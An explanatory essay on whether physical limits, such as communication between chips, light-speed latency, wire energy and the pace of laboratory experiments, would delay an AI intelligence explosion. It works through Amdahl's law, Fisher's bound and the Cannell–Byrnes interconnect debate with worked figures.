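# Whether physical limits will delay the singularity: communication between chips and the pace of physical experiments

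## The claim that physical limits would delay a singularity

The technological singularity is a hypothetical period of extremely fast technological progress. Most accounts trace it to an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, so that progress speeds up. Some doubts about this idea concern physical limits. A computer has to move data between its parts, which gets harder as the computer grows. An experiment can't run faster than the physical process it studies, however fast the experimenter thinks. *Google DeepMind Maps the Path From AGI to Superintelligence* (2026) reports that researchers at the company expect a gradual transition from artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI with the full range of human intellectual abilities) to something far beyond it, because of six constraints that include the speed of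 real-world experiments. Such a constraint might prevent a singularity altogether or only postpone it.

### Good's argument and Sandberg's list

The statistician I. J. Good gave the idea of a singularity its usual form. Good (1962) imagined starting with a machine that had the latent intelligence of a small lizard, working up to that of a baby Newton, teaching the machine how it was built and then asking it to design a larger and more economical one. He expected "an explosive development in science" at that stage. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) contains the version that people now quote. It defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every human in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than humans can, those machines could design still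 better ones, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

Those steps leave open how long one round of design takes. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) restated the argument with rough timescales, allowing decades for each step after human-level AI, though he thought years a reasonable guess for the last one. He also presented a related argument about speed. Suppose computing speed doubles after every two years of the designers' work, and the designers are themselves programs running on the computers. The first doubling takes two years. The designers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the next six months, and so on. Speed would therefore double infinitely often within 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years.

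Growth that became infinite at a finite date would be a singularity in the mathematical sense. Chalmers accepted that physics rules this out, but he thought that speed and intelligence might still go far beyond the human level before reaching physical limits. Walsh (2016) pointed out in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* that many believers in a singularity argue only for exponential growth, which remains finite at every date.

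In January 2011 the futurist Anders Sandberg put the question of pace to an email discussion list. He had come from a workshop on intelligence explosions, and the confidence of some participants had struck him. Some expected self-improvement to be so fast that the first project would win everything, others slow enough for several superintelligent systems to emerge. What, he asked, is the key factor limiting how fast intelligence can amplify itself? He offered seven candidates:

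- the rate of economic growth
- the availability of investment
- the gathering of empirical information, by experiment or by interaction with an environment
- the complexity of software
- hardware demands, set against the available hardware
- bandwidth
- lightspeed lags

Sandberg added that one could suggest many more limits, and asked how anyone could find out which are the most restrictive. Of the limits he listed, empirical information, bandwidth and lightspeed lags are the clearly physical ones. Hardware is partly physical, since better hardware comes out of experiments.

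### What counts as an explosion

In *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, the AGI researchers Loosemore and Goertzel (2011) considered all seven possible bottlenecks on the list and judged none likely to be significant. They argued that a working AGI would attract heavy investment, and that an AGI that found its own software too complex to improve could move to faster hardware instead. If the first AGI needed a supercomputer, it would be hard to copy, but they thought this would slow only the early stages. On bandwidth, light speed and experiments, they replied that both today's technology and the brain are far from the limits.

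How much physical limits matter to the argument in "Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable" depends largely on how the paper defines an explosion. The paper's explosion begins when an AGI able to understand its own design starts work in an AGI laboratory. It ends at 100H or 1,000H, where H stands for human-level general intelligence and 1,000H means, roughly, making discoveries at a thousand times the human rate. The paper concedes that no precise measure of intelligence extends that far. It sets no deadline, and even a process that took a century would count, because machines that create more powerful machines would be new and would change the rest of history.

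On this definition, a physical limit would refute Loosemore and Goertzel only if it kept machines below 100H permanently. Everything they claim could still be true if a limit stretched the climb from two years to eighty. In their own example, the first AGI takes either five years or two months to double its intelligence. Ten doublings multiply a quantity by 1,024, so at a constant pace the machines would reach 1,000H after fifty years in the slow case and twenty months in the fast one. Loosemore and Goertzel call the difference in the underlying processes "fairly minor", which may be fair as a point about mechanism. But for a government that has to prepare, the difference of about 48 years is most of what matters.

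They themselves write that a 1,000H machine might bring the next thousand years of science and technology in a single year, "assuming that the speed of physical experimentation did not become a significant factor". If that assumption is wrong, slow experiments might delay the progress.

In a more recent dispute, about training data, the two sides also agree that there will be a delay but disagree about its length. *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, concedes in the rest of its title that the bottlenecks will slow the explosion down. Tom Reed, a sceptic and former researcher at the governance institute GovAI, told the news outlet Transformer for its article *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* that the need for data will definitely slow an explosion.

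### Faster thought and better thought

A thousandfold gain in intelligence, as Loosemore and Goertzel use the term, could come from faster thinking or better thinking. They think the quality of thought is harder to raise and may have limits that nobody understands, so they base their argument on speed. Ordinary human thinking run a thousand times faster would be enough for their case.

In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the AI theorist Marcus Hutter distinguishes more sharply between speed and intelligence. He imagines a society of agents in a simulated world, running on ever more powerful computers. Measured in outside time, life in that society speeds up enormously. He regards this speed explosion as inevitable in the scenario, but he does not think an intelligence explosion necessarily accompanies it. Agents who speed up together with their surroundings would notice only a normal rate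 of progress. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists a related objection from Walsh, who argues that a dog will never beat a decent human at chess, however much its thinking is sped up. The example shows that speed cannot make up for a missing ability, but it is a weaker objection to Loosemore and Goertzel's argument, which starts from a machine that can already do the research.

Hutter's agents don't notice the speedup because their whole world speeds up with them. A physical laboratory would stay at its usual pace, and Hutter remarks in passing that some things, such as discovering new physics, would be harder or impossible in a virtual world. To a researcher who thinks a thousand times faster than a human, a one-day test seems to last almost three years, and a message that crosses a computer in a millisecond seems to take a second. Sandberg observed in an essay on planet-sized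 computers that communication delays seem longer from the inside as processing gets faster. Speed alone therefore makes both limits more of a nuisance to the thinker. Better thinking might ease them if a cleverer researcher can learn the same thing from fewer or shorter experiments. Speed might also help with this, since a fast thinker has years of subjective time to plan each test. How much planning can save is an empirical question, and the answer probably differs a good deal between sciences.

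### Three feedback loops

AI could improve AI through several processes, and physical limits affect some more than others. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI develops better training algorithms and other improvements that need no new hardware. In the chip technology loop, AI designs better chips, including by doing the research now done at firms such as the chip designer NVIDIA, the manufacturer TSMC and the toolmaker ASML. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more chips.

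The chip technology loop depends most on physical experiments, because researchers have to make and measure a new material or manufacturing process to find out whether it works. Chip production also takes physical time, since it needs factories and power stations, but more of that time goes to building than to research. Software experiments run on computers rather than in laboratories, and large ones use many chips that must keep exchanging data. Limits on communication between chips therefore affect the software loop directly, while limits on laboratory work affect it only through the supply of better chips.

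Davidson and colleagues also estimate how far each loop can go before it reaches physical limits. They measure this in tenfold increases in effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it.

| Feedback loop | Room for growth (factors of ten) | What sets the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Software | about 13, possibly more | the most efficient learning that is possible |
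| Chip technology | about 2 with the current kind of chip, about 6 in total | the minimum energy for erasing a bit |
| Chip production | about 5, plus 9 more from space | solar energy on Earth, then the sun's whole output |

The figure for chip technology compares present chips with Landauer's limit, a physical bound on the energy needed to erase information. Present chips perform about 10¹³ FLOP (floating-point operations, the unit used to count the arithmetic in AI training) per joule. Landauer's limit allows about 3 × 10²⁰ bit erasures per joule. At roughly ten erasures per operation, that is 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule, about three million times better than today. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, might be even more efficient.

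The software estimate is much less certain. It starts with the ratio between an assumed future training run of 10²⁹ FLOP and the 10²⁴ FLOP that the three attribute to a human lifetime of learning, which is five factors of ten. It then adds between four and twelve more for better data and better algorithms than the brain's. They call the work a rough research note. Still, a thousandfold gain is only three factors of ten. Effective compute is not the same as intelligence, and nobody knows how much a gain in one would increase the other, but limits this high are a poor argument that physics would prevent a singularity. Whether physical limits would delay one remains open, because the distance to a limit doesn't determine how quickly AI would approach it.

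### Bandwidth, latency and energy per bit

The interconnect is the set of wires, optical links and switches that carry data within and between chips. Engineers judge it by bandwidth, latency and energy per bit, each of which has a counterpart when a library sends books to another town by lorry. Bandwidth is the amount of data a link carries per second, like the number of books that arrive per day. Latency is the time a message takes to arrive. Even the smallest message has this delay, just as a lorry carrying a single pamphlet still has to make the whole five-hour drive. Energy per bit is the energy used to move one bit over the link, usually given in picojoules (trillionths of a joule), like the fuel burned per book.

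Adding a second lorry doubles the bandwidth but doesn't reduce the latency. If the librarians must read each reply before writing the next question, every exchange still takes ten hours, even with a hundred lorries.

Money and engineering can keep increasing bandwidth for a long time, but latency cannot fall below the time light takes to travel between chips, about a billionth of a second for every 30 centimetres. Sandberg (2018) expected significant gains in bandwidth, but judged that communication already runs at the physical speed limit while processing speed remains far from its limit. If he is right, processors can keep getting faster, but signals will take as long as before to travel the same distance between them.

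### Amdahl's law

Waiting for messages between chips and waiting for experiments both limit how much a project can speed up, and Amdahl's law describes both limits. The law is named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that the part of a program that must run in sequence limits how much faster the program can run on many processors.

Let a project take one unit of time. A fraction *p* of it is work that faster machines can speed up, and the remaining 1 − *p* is work that they cannot. If the machines do their part *s* times faster, that part takes *p*/*s*, and the whole project takes (1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*. The overall speed-up *S* is the old duration divided by the new one:

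S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If a research project is 80% thinking and 20% waiting for physical results, making the thinking 1,000 times faster cuts the project to 0.2 + 0.0008 = 0.2008 of its original duration, so it runs 4.98 times faster. Infinitely fast thinking would make it only 5 times faster.

| Share of the project that is thinking | Speed-up if thinking is 10 times faster | Speed-up if thinking is 1,000 times faster | Ceiling |
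|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 19.6 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 9.9 | 500 | 1,000 |

A thousand years of science in one year is a very demanding forecast. If the whole speedup comes from faster thinking, a project that originally spent even a thousandth of its time waiting on physical processes would lose about half of that speedup.

The law describes a single project, whereas an intelligence explosion is a chain of projects, each making the next one faster. Applying the same split to the two-year doubling cycle from the speed argument gives 1.6 years of thinking, which halves with each doubling, and 0.4 years of physical work, which stays fixed. The successive doublings take 2.0, 1.2, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 years, and later ones approach 0.4 years, so speed no longer becomes infinite in a finite time. But ten doublings, enough for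 a thousandfold gain in speed, still take only 7.2 years, compared with 4 if the whole cycle is thinking. With an even split between thinking and physical work, they take 12. A delay of decades would need a physical wait of several years in every doubling.

These percentages are illustrative, and the formula treats them as fixed, though they can change in real laboratories. Researchers with more time to think may choose better experiments and need fewer of them. They can also think about one test while another runs, or run many tests at once. On the other hand, the physical share may grow as the easy questions run out. The formula alone therefore cannot determine the length of the delay, which depends on how much communication limits the computers that train and run AI systems, and how much research has to wait for experiments that faster thinking cannot shorten.

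## Why communication costs grow with the size of a computer

A larger computer has more processors, but messages have farther to travel between them, and the number of links across its middle grows more slowly than the number of processors. Both problems come from geometry, so better components can reduce but not remove them.

### Surface and volume

If processors are arranged in a cube and each is linked to its nearest neighbour on every side, a cube with 10 processors along each edge holds 1,000 processors, and a flat cut through the middle crosses 100 links. Doubling the edge gives eight times as many processors (8,000) but only four times as many links across the cut (400), so each processor's share of the bandwidth across the middle halves. The outer surface also grows fourfold, so each processor's share of the bandwidth for data coming in from outside halves too. Markov (2014), in *Limits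 on Fundamental Limits to Computation*, notes that this already affects single chips, whose external links depend on perimeter or surface while their capacity grows with area or volume.

How much this matters depends on where the data has to go. In a weather simulation, a processor that handles one block of atmosphere mostly exchanges data with the processors for the neighbouring blocks. The number of links between neighbours grows in proportion to the number of processors, so each processor in a larger cube of processors can do this work as fast as in a smaller one.

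In sorting a long list, by contrast, an item can start and end anywhere, so about half of all items have to cross the middle of the machine. With *N* processors holding one item each, the middle has about N^(2/3) links, and getting the items through takes time proportional to N^(1/3). *Fine-Grained Computation in 3-Space* (Stout, 2024) cites a sorting method that achieves this. Sorting eight times as many items on eight times as many processors therefore takes twice as long. The larger machine still sorts four times as many items per second, but that is only half the increase in processors.

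IBM's Blue Gene supercomputers connected their processors in a three-dimensional torus, a cubic grid with extra links joining opposite faces. *CLEX* (2016), which proposes a different supercomputer design, gives the worst case for this layout. A torus with 100 processors along each edge has a million processors and three million links, but only 20,000 of those links join one half of the machine to the other. A program that sends all its traffic across the middle can therefore use less than 1% of the total bandwidth.

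Engineers can get around this by adding long links. In a network called a full fat tree, bandwidth across the middle grows in proportion to the number of servers. *Wafer-Scale Fast Fourier Transforms* (2022) compares the two approaches on the Fourier transform, a calculation in which every output depends on every input. A chip the size of a silicon wafer, with a flat grid of 512 by 512 processors, can move 3.5 terabytes per second across its middle. The supercomputer Summit, which has a fat tree and is roughly 100 times the size and cost, can move about 115 terabytes per second. Yet the chip performed about as well as clusters on transforms of common sizes, because it delivers small messages about a thousand times faster. Bandwidth across the middle is therefore a poor guide to performance when messages are small and frequent.

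Long links also take up space, and *Parametric Estimation of the Ultimate Size of Hypercomputers* (2011) calculates how much. If a machine of width *L* contains *N* wires of cross-section σ, and their average length is proportional to *L*, the wires fill a volume of about σNL. The machine's volume is proportional to L³, so *L* must be at least about √(σN) for the wires to fit. The width therefore grows with the square root of the number of wires, whereas the width of a tightly packed cube of processors grows only with the cube root of their number. With the paper's figure of a tenth of a square millimetre per wire, 100 million wires need a machine about 3.5 metres across, and 10 billion need about 35 metres. Adding wires can let bandwidth grow as fast as arithmetic capacity, but it also makes the machine larger, so signals have to travel farther.

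Cooling also adds to the distance between chips. Heat has to leave through the surface, as Prada and Mali (2025) point out in *Realizable Circuit Complexity*, so a solid block of chips becomes harder to cool as it grows. Real machines therefore need gaps between their chips.

### Work that needs little data

Some calculations do so much arithmetic on each number that the shortage of links hardly matters. The main example is matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the arithmetic in neural networks. Multiplying two *d* by *d* matrices produces d² results. Each result takes *d* multiplications and about *d* additions, for a total of about 2d³ operations. The two input matrices and the output matrix together contain 3d² numbers. The calculation therefore does about 2d/3 operations per number, which is 20 if *d* is 30 and 2,000 if *d* is 3,000.

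A processor multiplies matrices too large for its local memory in blocks, and larger blocks reduce the amount of data it has to move. *Supercomputers as a Continuous Medium* (Karp, Jansson and colleagues, 2024) uses a known lower limit on this traffic. If local memory holds *S* numbers, multiplying two *n* by *n* matrices takes 2n³ operations and requires moving at least about 2n³/√S numbers, or about one number for every √S operations. Quadrupling the memory halves this minimum.

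For the cube, this reduction in traffic more than makes up for the shortage of surface. Doubling the edge multiplies both the arithmetic and the memory by eight. Traffic per operation falls by a factor of √8, or about 2.8, so total traffic into the cube rises only 2.8-fold while the surface grows fourfold. On a flat chip, bandwidth only just keeps up, because doubling the edge quadruples the arithmetic and memory and doubles both the traffic and the perimeter.

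Other computations gain much less from extra memory. Karp and colleagues count 17 operations for every 7 numbers moved in one round of the conjugate gradient method, a standard way of solving large systems of equations. Extra memory hardly helps this method until it can hold much of the problem. The Fourier transform falls in between, since its operations per number moved grow with the logarithm of the memory.

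Communication therefore limits AI less than much of scientific computing. But this advantage depends on each chip having a large block of the work, and spreading a job of fixed size over more chips makes each block smaller.

### Fisher's bound

Even with unlimited bandwidth, signals take time to travel. In *Your favorite parallel algorithms might not be as fast as you think*, the mathematician David Fisher (1988) showed how this limits any parallel machine. Suppose that processors fill space at a fixed density, each performs one operation per step, and a signal takes one step to reach the next processor.

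An operation performed *s* steps before the end can affect the result only if it happened within *s* processors of where the result is produced, because a signal from farther away would arrive too late. In three dimensions, the number of processors within that distance is proportional to s³. Over *t* steps, the total number of operations that can affect the result is therefore proportional to t⁴. In *d* dimensions, it is proportional to t^(d+1), with one power for each dimension of space and one for time.

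A computation that takes *T* steps on a single processor, and has no shortcut, needs *T* operations. They must all fit into that region, so t^(d+1) has to be at least about *T*. Hence:

t ≥ about T^(1/(d+1))

Markov gives the two cases that matter in practice, a cube root for flat machines and a fourth root for three-dimensional ones. Fisher's full result, as Prada and Mali state it, also sets minimums based on the amount of data. A computation in *d* dimensions with *I* inputs and *K* outputs needs at least about I^(1/d) steps and at least about K^(1/d) steps, because signals have to cross the space that the inputs and outputs take up.

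A job of 10²⁰ operations takes at least about 100,000 steps on any three-dimensional machine, because the minimum is roughly the fourth root of the number of operations. A flat machine needs at least 4.6 million steps. Finishing in 100,000 steps would require an average of about 10¹⁵ busy processors, and adding more would not make the job faster.

Existing computers are nowhere near this bound. The American supercomputer Frontier has been measured at about 1.1 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, so it would need about 91 seconds for the job. If a step takes a billionth of a second, that is 91 billion steps, almost a million times the minimum. Frontier is limited by its number of processors, well before the speed of signals becomes the limit in Fisher's sense.

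Markov nevertheless calls the bound "reasonably tight", and Stout's method for multiplying matrices supports this, since it reaches the bound's exponent. The method cuts each matrix into quarters, sends the eight resulting products to the eight corners of a cube of processors, and repeats the division within each corner. With *P* processors, the arithmetic takes about n³/P steps and the data has to travel a distance of about P^(1/3), so adding processors shortens the arithmetic but lengthens the journey. The two are equal when *P* is n^(9/4), and the whole job then takes about n^(3/4) steps, the fourth root of n³. No other arrangement can improve on that exponent for this method of multiplying, although constant factors, which Fisher's bound ignores, could still make a large difference.

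Prada and Mali also derive a stricter limit for machines that must take in all their inputs at once. In three dimensions, the minimum time then grows with the square root of the number of inputs instead of the cube root. Stout's machines can sort faster than this limit because they start with the data already spread through them.

### Crossing time and the best size for a machine

In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, the physicist Seth Lloyd compares the time light takes to cross a computer with the time the computer needs for one operation on a bit. The crossing time is 2R/c, where *R* is the computer's radius and *c* is the speed of light. In a hypothetical one-kilogram, one-litre computer that runs as fast as quantum mechanics allows, each bit could change about 10 billion times while a signal travelled 10 centimetres.

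Such a machine would be very good at many independent calculations but much worse at one long chain of steps that depend on distant parts of the machine. Lloyd concludes that compact computers are better for serial work, while work that divides easily can use larger ones. Communication delays already affect ordinary chips. At 5 billion cycles per second, light travels 6 centimetres per cycle, and Markov notes that a signal can no longer cross a whole chip in that time.

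Karp and colleagues turned this trade-off into a model of a whole supercomputer. They treat the machine as a continuous medium, with arithmetic, memory and bandwidth spread evenly through it, and add up three times:

run time = Q/(b·v) + W/(a·v) + D(v)/c

Here *v* is the amount of the machine in use, *Q* is the data moved to and from memory, and *W* is the number of operations. The bandwidth and arithmetic speed of each unit of the machine are *b* and *a*, and *D(v)* is the distance a message must travel. Using more of the machine shortens the time spent on memory transfers and arithmetic but lengthens the time messages spend traveling. Beyond some size, a given job therefore runs faster on part of the machine than on all of it.

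They then imagined a flat machine made of nothing but NVIDIA A100 chips, with signals moving at the speed of light, and compared it with one a billion times denser in arithmetic, bandwidth and memory. For Fourier transforms and the conjugate gradient method, the denser machine was at best little more than 1,000 times faster. The width of a flat machine grows with the square root of its area, so balancing the time signals take to cross it against the time for the rest of the work gives a shortest run time that falls with the cube root of the density. The cube root of a billion is 1,000. Fisher's bound for flat machines contains the same cube root. Matrix multiplication could gain more, because each of its results depends on only a small part of the machine.

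Karp and colleagues' conclusion that computers are quickly approaching the fundamental limit on communication speed seems too strong for the machines they describe. The Frontier supercomputer occupies about 370 square metres, so it is roughly 19 metres across if it is square. Light would cross it in 64 nanoseconds, whereas messages on recent supercomputer networks take about 1,000. Better switches and software might therefore shorten the delay as much as fifteenfold before the speed of light became the obstacle. The thousandfold ceiling also applies to a job of fixed size, and a denser machine could do far larger jobs. However, the model leaves out congestion and lets bandwidth grow in proportion to the size of the machine, so it includes the delay caused by distance but not the shortage of links across the middle of the machine.

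### Brains, buildings and continents

Loosemore and Goertzel expect neither bandwidth nor light speed to stop the first thousandfold gain. They think AGIs are very unlikely to sit idle waiting for bandwidth to communicate with one another, because research divides into so many separate problems.

They allow for one exception within a single AGI. If every part of its working memory had to be linked to every other part, the demand for bandwidth would grow much faster than the number of parts. A thousand parts would need about half a million links, and two thousand would need about two million. That might limit the depth of an AGI's thought, but they expect its speed to rise by several orders of magnitude first, because the brain's signals are so slow. Replacing nerve signals with silicon and copper might give a thousandfold speed-up, which they consider conservative. They find it implausible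 that light-speed delays would set in at almost exactly the brain's current speed, which is the only way such delays could prevent the speed-up.

One way to check the argument is to calculate crossing times. Light in optical fibre travels at about 200,000 kilometres per second, and 10 metres per second is a reasonable round figure for nerve signals.

| System | Width | Signal speed | Crossing time | Compared with a brain |
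|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human brain | 0.1 m | 10 m/s | 10 milliseconds | – |
| Machine in one building | 300 m | 200,000 km/s | 1.5 microseconds | about 6,700 times faster |
| Machine spread over continents | 10,000 km | 200,000 km/s | 50 milliseconds | 5 times slower |

Loosemore and Goertzel are right about light speed for a computer that fits in one building. If a machine thought like a brain but 1,000 times faster, signals would have to cross it in 10 microseconds, which allows a width of 2 kilometres. Some nerve fibres carry signals at up to about 100 metres per second, and using that figure for the brain would shrink the building's speed advantage to a factor of about 670. Delays in switches would reduce it further.

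But the coincidence argument leaves out the size of the machine. Signals in fibre are 20 million times as fast as the nerve signals in the table. A 300-metre machine is 3,000 times as wide as a brain, which reduces that advantage by a factor of 3,000. In a machine 10,000 kilometres wide, signals would take longer to get across than nerve signals take to cross a brain. Light-speed delays could therefore limit a brain-like design without any coincidence, if its parts had to be far enough apart.

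The comparison also assumes that an AI system needs no more exchanges across its full width than a brain does for the same thought. If it needed 100 times as many, the 6,700-fold advantage would fall to 67-fold. Training large models takes very long chains of such exchanges, so there is a size of training run, called the latency wall, that cannot be completed in a given time with any number of chips.

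The bandwidth argument is weaker because it also depends on how slowly neurons signal. An electronic link can carry billions of bits per second, while a neuron sends at most about a thousand pulses per second, so one link can carry as much data as a great many nerve fibres. But the brain has an enormous number of fibres, and total traffic matters as much as the speed of each connection. Whether a machine can run enough links depends partly on the energy needed to send each bit.

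A single mind spread over continents could hardly think faster than a human if each thought needed signals from all its parts. Separate minds, each in its own building, could run at a thousand times human speed and still collaborate easily, because a message sent 10,000 kilometres would seem to them to take 50 seconds. The same message would seem to take 14 hours at a million times human speed, and about 19 months at a billion times.

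Jacob Cannell argues in the blog post *Subjective Relativity, Time Dilation and Divergence*, from about 2011, that fast minds separated by long distances would drift apart. He compares the time a message takes to arrive with the time a single nerve signal takes, roughly one millisecond. When messengers took months to cross a continent, the delay was more than a billion times as long as a nerve signal. Groups developed new ideas and habits faster than these could spread, so languages and cultures split. Today a message takes 200 to 300 milliseconds to go around the world, only a few hundred times as long as a nerve signal, and cultures are converging again. If minds thought a million times faster, the ratio would rise to about 100 million, roughly its level before the telegraph. Cannell thinks that at a billion times human speed, even a world government or a global market would be unlikely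 to hold together.

The speed of light would also limit the size of each mind. A brain-like machine running at a million times human speed could be at most about 2 metres across if it were to keep the brain's ratio between the time a signal takes to cross it and the time a thought takes. At a billion times human speed, the limit would be about 2 millimetres. A machine that size would be smaller than the desktop box Cannell suggests, and hard to power and cool.

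His historical comparison supports the claim that distant groups would drift apart better than the claim that progress would be delayed. European science progressed rapidly when letters took weeks to arrive, and isolated groups of fast minds could do the same, though they would duplicate some work. The drift would also be slight at a thousand times human speed, which is all that Loosemore and Goertzel's intelligence explosion requires. A commenter on Cannell's post added that an electronic mind need not always run at full speed. A project with sites on several continents could slow its minds down to keep them working together, but it would lose some of their speed advantage.

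## Copper wires, optical links and the bandwidth between chips

A signal can cross a building-sized computer much faster than a nerve signal crosses a brain. But the computer also needs enough links to carry its traffic, and every link uses energy. Copper wires are cheap and efficient over short distances. Optical links use most of their energy converting electrical signals to light and back, so their energy use rises little with distance. The distance at which engineers have to switch from copper to optical links largely determines how many chips can exchange data at full speed.

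### Why a wire uses energy

Wires on a chip carry bits as voltages. To send a 1, a transistor connects the wire to a supply of perhaps half a volt. To send a 0, another transistor connects it to zero volts. The wire and the metal around it form a capacitor, so charge has to flow in before the voltage can rise and flow out before it can fall. Resistance turns some of the energy of that flow into heat. If *C* is the capacitance and *V* is the voltage, each rise or fall produces about this much heat:

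E = ½CV²

A wire's capacitance is proportional to its length, so doubling the length doubles the energy needed to charge it, while doubling the voltage quadruples that energy. Sending a bit that repeats the previous one takes almost no energy, because no charge has to move.

A commenter on *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses*, a blog post by the physicist Steven Byrnes, cites measurements of Intel's 14-nanometre chips, in which wire capacitance can be as low as 0.15 femtofarads per micrometre. A millimetre of such wire uses 0.075 picojoules each time the voltage changes at one volt, and 0.019 picojoules at half a volt.

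Cables between chips are much thicker than the wires on a chip, and the signal travels along them as a wave, so the sender doesn't have to charge the whole cable for each bit. At 200 gigabits per second, a one-metre cable contains about 1,000 bits at any moment. The main difficulty is that copper weakens and blurs fast signals, and the chips at both ends use energy to correct the damage.

*VCSEL-based CPO for Scale-Up in A.I. Datacenter* (Kohli and Teissier, 2026) estimates the energy needed for each step in sending data between chips. Inside a processor, data moves on hundreds of slow connections at about 4 gigabits per second each. Combining them into a few fast ones takes about 0.25 picojoules per bit. Packing two bits into each pulse, by using four voltage levels instead of two, takes another 0.25. Correcting distortion in the signal takes about 0.5 picojoules per bit if the signal only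 has to reach the edge of the circuit board, but more than 4 over longer links. In total, sending data over a copper cable of up to a metre takes about 5 picojoules per bit.

### Does physics set a minimum price?

Jacob Cannell argued in *Brain Efficiency* that the wires in ordinary chips are already close to a physical minimum. Landauer's limit for erasing a bit is about 0.02 electronvolts at room temperature, but he says erasing one reliably takes about one electronvolt. He treats a wire as a row of tiles about a nanometre long, roughly the wavelength of an electron with that energy. Each tile uses that much energy to pass the bit to the next. With a million tiles per millimetre, this comes to about 0.1 picojoules per bit per millimetre at one volt. He expects that a tenth of the voltage and elaborate error correction would reduce this to about 0.01.

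These figures match real chips well, and Cannell takes this as support for his model. If he is right, better chips can add little to an intelligence explosion, because most of the possible energy savings have already been made. He calculates that reading 10¹⁵ bits, enough to describe a brain-sized neural network, from memory 3 centimetres away would take about 3 kilojoules. Doing this 100 times a second would take 300 kilowatts, whereas a brain runs on about 10 watts.

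Byrnes replies that moving a bit requires no minimum amount of energy. The information stored on Earth travels around the sun every year using almost no energy. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, by a blogger who writes as DaemonicSigil, gives the example of a full hard drive drifting through space. Landauer's limit applies to erasing the drive's data, but not to carrying it.

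According to Byrnes, real wires use so much energy because they run at the voltage that transistors need. A transistor blocks current with an energy barrier, which the voltage raises or lowers. Heat carries some electrons over the barrier, so reliable switching takes about 500 millivolts. A wire needs only about 0.7 millivolts to keep a signal well above thermal noise, but chips use the same voltage for both, about 700 times what the wires require. Since energy is proportional to the square of the voltage, the wires use several hundred thousand times more energy than necessary, or about a million times in Byrnes's round numbers.

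The two accounts give similar figures at one volt, 0.1 picojoules per millimetre from Cannell and 0.075 from the capacitance formula. Lowering the voltage to a tenth of a volt cuts Cannell's estimate tenfold, to 0.01, but cuts the formula's a hundredfold, to 0.00075. The formula is standard circuit theory, so the similarity at one volt looks like a coincidence, as Byrnes suspected.

Copper cables also use less energy than Cannell estimated. A cable that uses 5 picojoules per bit over a metre uses 0.005 picojoules per bit per millimetre, including the electronics at both ends. *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*, which reports the results of a contest to check Cannell's claims, reproduces a calculation by a contestant, spxtr, that a rigid 100-metre coaxial cable could in theory lose as little as 0.00005 picojoules per bit per millimetre, 200 times less than Cannell's lower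 figure. A real link would use more, because the calculation assumes perfect coding and leaves out the transmitter and receiver.

Cannell answered that he had meant a trade-off between energy and space. Thick cables and electromagnetic waves can be much more efficient, but they are too large for the billions of short connections inside a chip. He had also limited his claim to conventional computers and excluded optical and superconducting links from the start. The contest's organiser, who called himself a layman, at first sympathised with Cannell but came to think the tile model was probably invalid.

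Byrnes is right that thermodynamics doesn't determine how much energy a wire must use, but he doesn't claim that anyone knows how to mass-produce wires that use far less. The options he lists include a tiny voltage converter at every transistor, and switches with moving parts that respond to much lower voltages. A few have worked in laboratories, though an IBM group seems to have abandoned one of the converters, and Byrnes is not "holding [his] breath" for any of them to reach factories. Cannell's figures may therefore describe the next few generations of chips quite well, even though his explanation is wrong. Achieving the millionfold energy saving would require a new kind of switch, and developing one would take years of making and testing physical devices unless AI could shorten that work. Energy use is easier to reduce in links between chips, because optical links already work there.

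### Arithmetic has grown faster than bandwidth

*AI and Memory Wall* (Gholami, Yao and colleagues, 2024) compared the growth of arithmetic speed and bandwidth in server hardware over 20 years. Every two years, peak arithmetic speed grew 3-fold, memory bandwidth (the rate at which a processor can read from its main memory) 1.6-fold, and interconnect bandwidth 1.4-fold. Over the whole period, arithmetic speed grew by a factor of about 60,000, memory bandwidth by 100 and interconnect bandwidth by 30. Server hardware can therefore do about 2,000 times as much arithmetic for each byte its processors can exchange as it could 20 years earlier.

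William Wulf and Sally McKee anticipated a limit like this in 1995, when they coined the term "memory wall". Suppose one in five of a program's operations needs a number from main memory. If fetching that number takes more than five times as long as an operation, memory limits the program's speed, however fast the arithmetic becomes.

Comparing recent NVIDIA GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do most AI arithmetic) can show whether the gap is still growing. These GPUs exchange data over NVLink, NVIDIA's own fast connection. The table uses NVIDIA's published specifications and counts arithmetic on 32-bit numbers, a format that all five generations support.

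| GPU generation | Trillion operations per second (32-bit) | NVLink bandwidth per GPU (TB/s) | Operations per byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 (2017) | 15.7 | 0.3 | 52 |
| A100 (2020) | 19.5 | 0.6 | 33 |
| Hopper (2022) | 67 | 0.9 | 74 |
| Blackwell (2024) | 80 | 1.8 | 44 |
| Rubin (2026) | 130 | 3.6 | 36 |

By this measure the gap has stopped growing. Arithmetic speed increased about eightfold from V100 to Rubin, and NVLink bandwidth increased twelvefold. But AI training does most of its arithmetic in matrix circuits that use much shorter numbers, and for that arithmetic the gap is still growing quickly. The V100 could do 125 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, or about 420 for each byte NVLink could carry. NVIDIA gives Rubin's training speed as 35,000 trillion operations per second on 4-bit numbers, or about 9,700 per byte, which is 23 times the V100's ratio.

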